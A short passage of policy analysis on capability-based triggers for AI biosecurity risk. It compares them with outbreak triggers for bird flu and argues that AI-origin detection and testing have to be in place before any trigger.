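The approach resembles the thresholds that participants in Paris supported in 2025, and the triggers for outbreaks that NTI's participants wanted in 2021. Panjabi's triggers depend on what people manage to do with AI, rather than on a model's test scores. Anthropic's five cases would not have set off the first trigger, because the users were already scientists. The laboratory trial of novices would not have set it off either, at least for models from mid-2025.

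AI differs from the bird flu case in that some of the paired actions are also needed to detect the trigger. In 2023 hospitals were already counting cases, so officials could see whether the trigger had occurred before they spent any money. With AI, a DNA company may not know that a dangerous sequence came from an AI tool unless there is a watermark or some other record. Without independent testing, the first sign that a novice had solved a problem that normally takes an expert might be a confession or an outbreak. Testing and tracing would therefore have to be in place beforehand, and only the later steps, such as withdrawing a model or restricting who can use it, could safely wait for the trigger.
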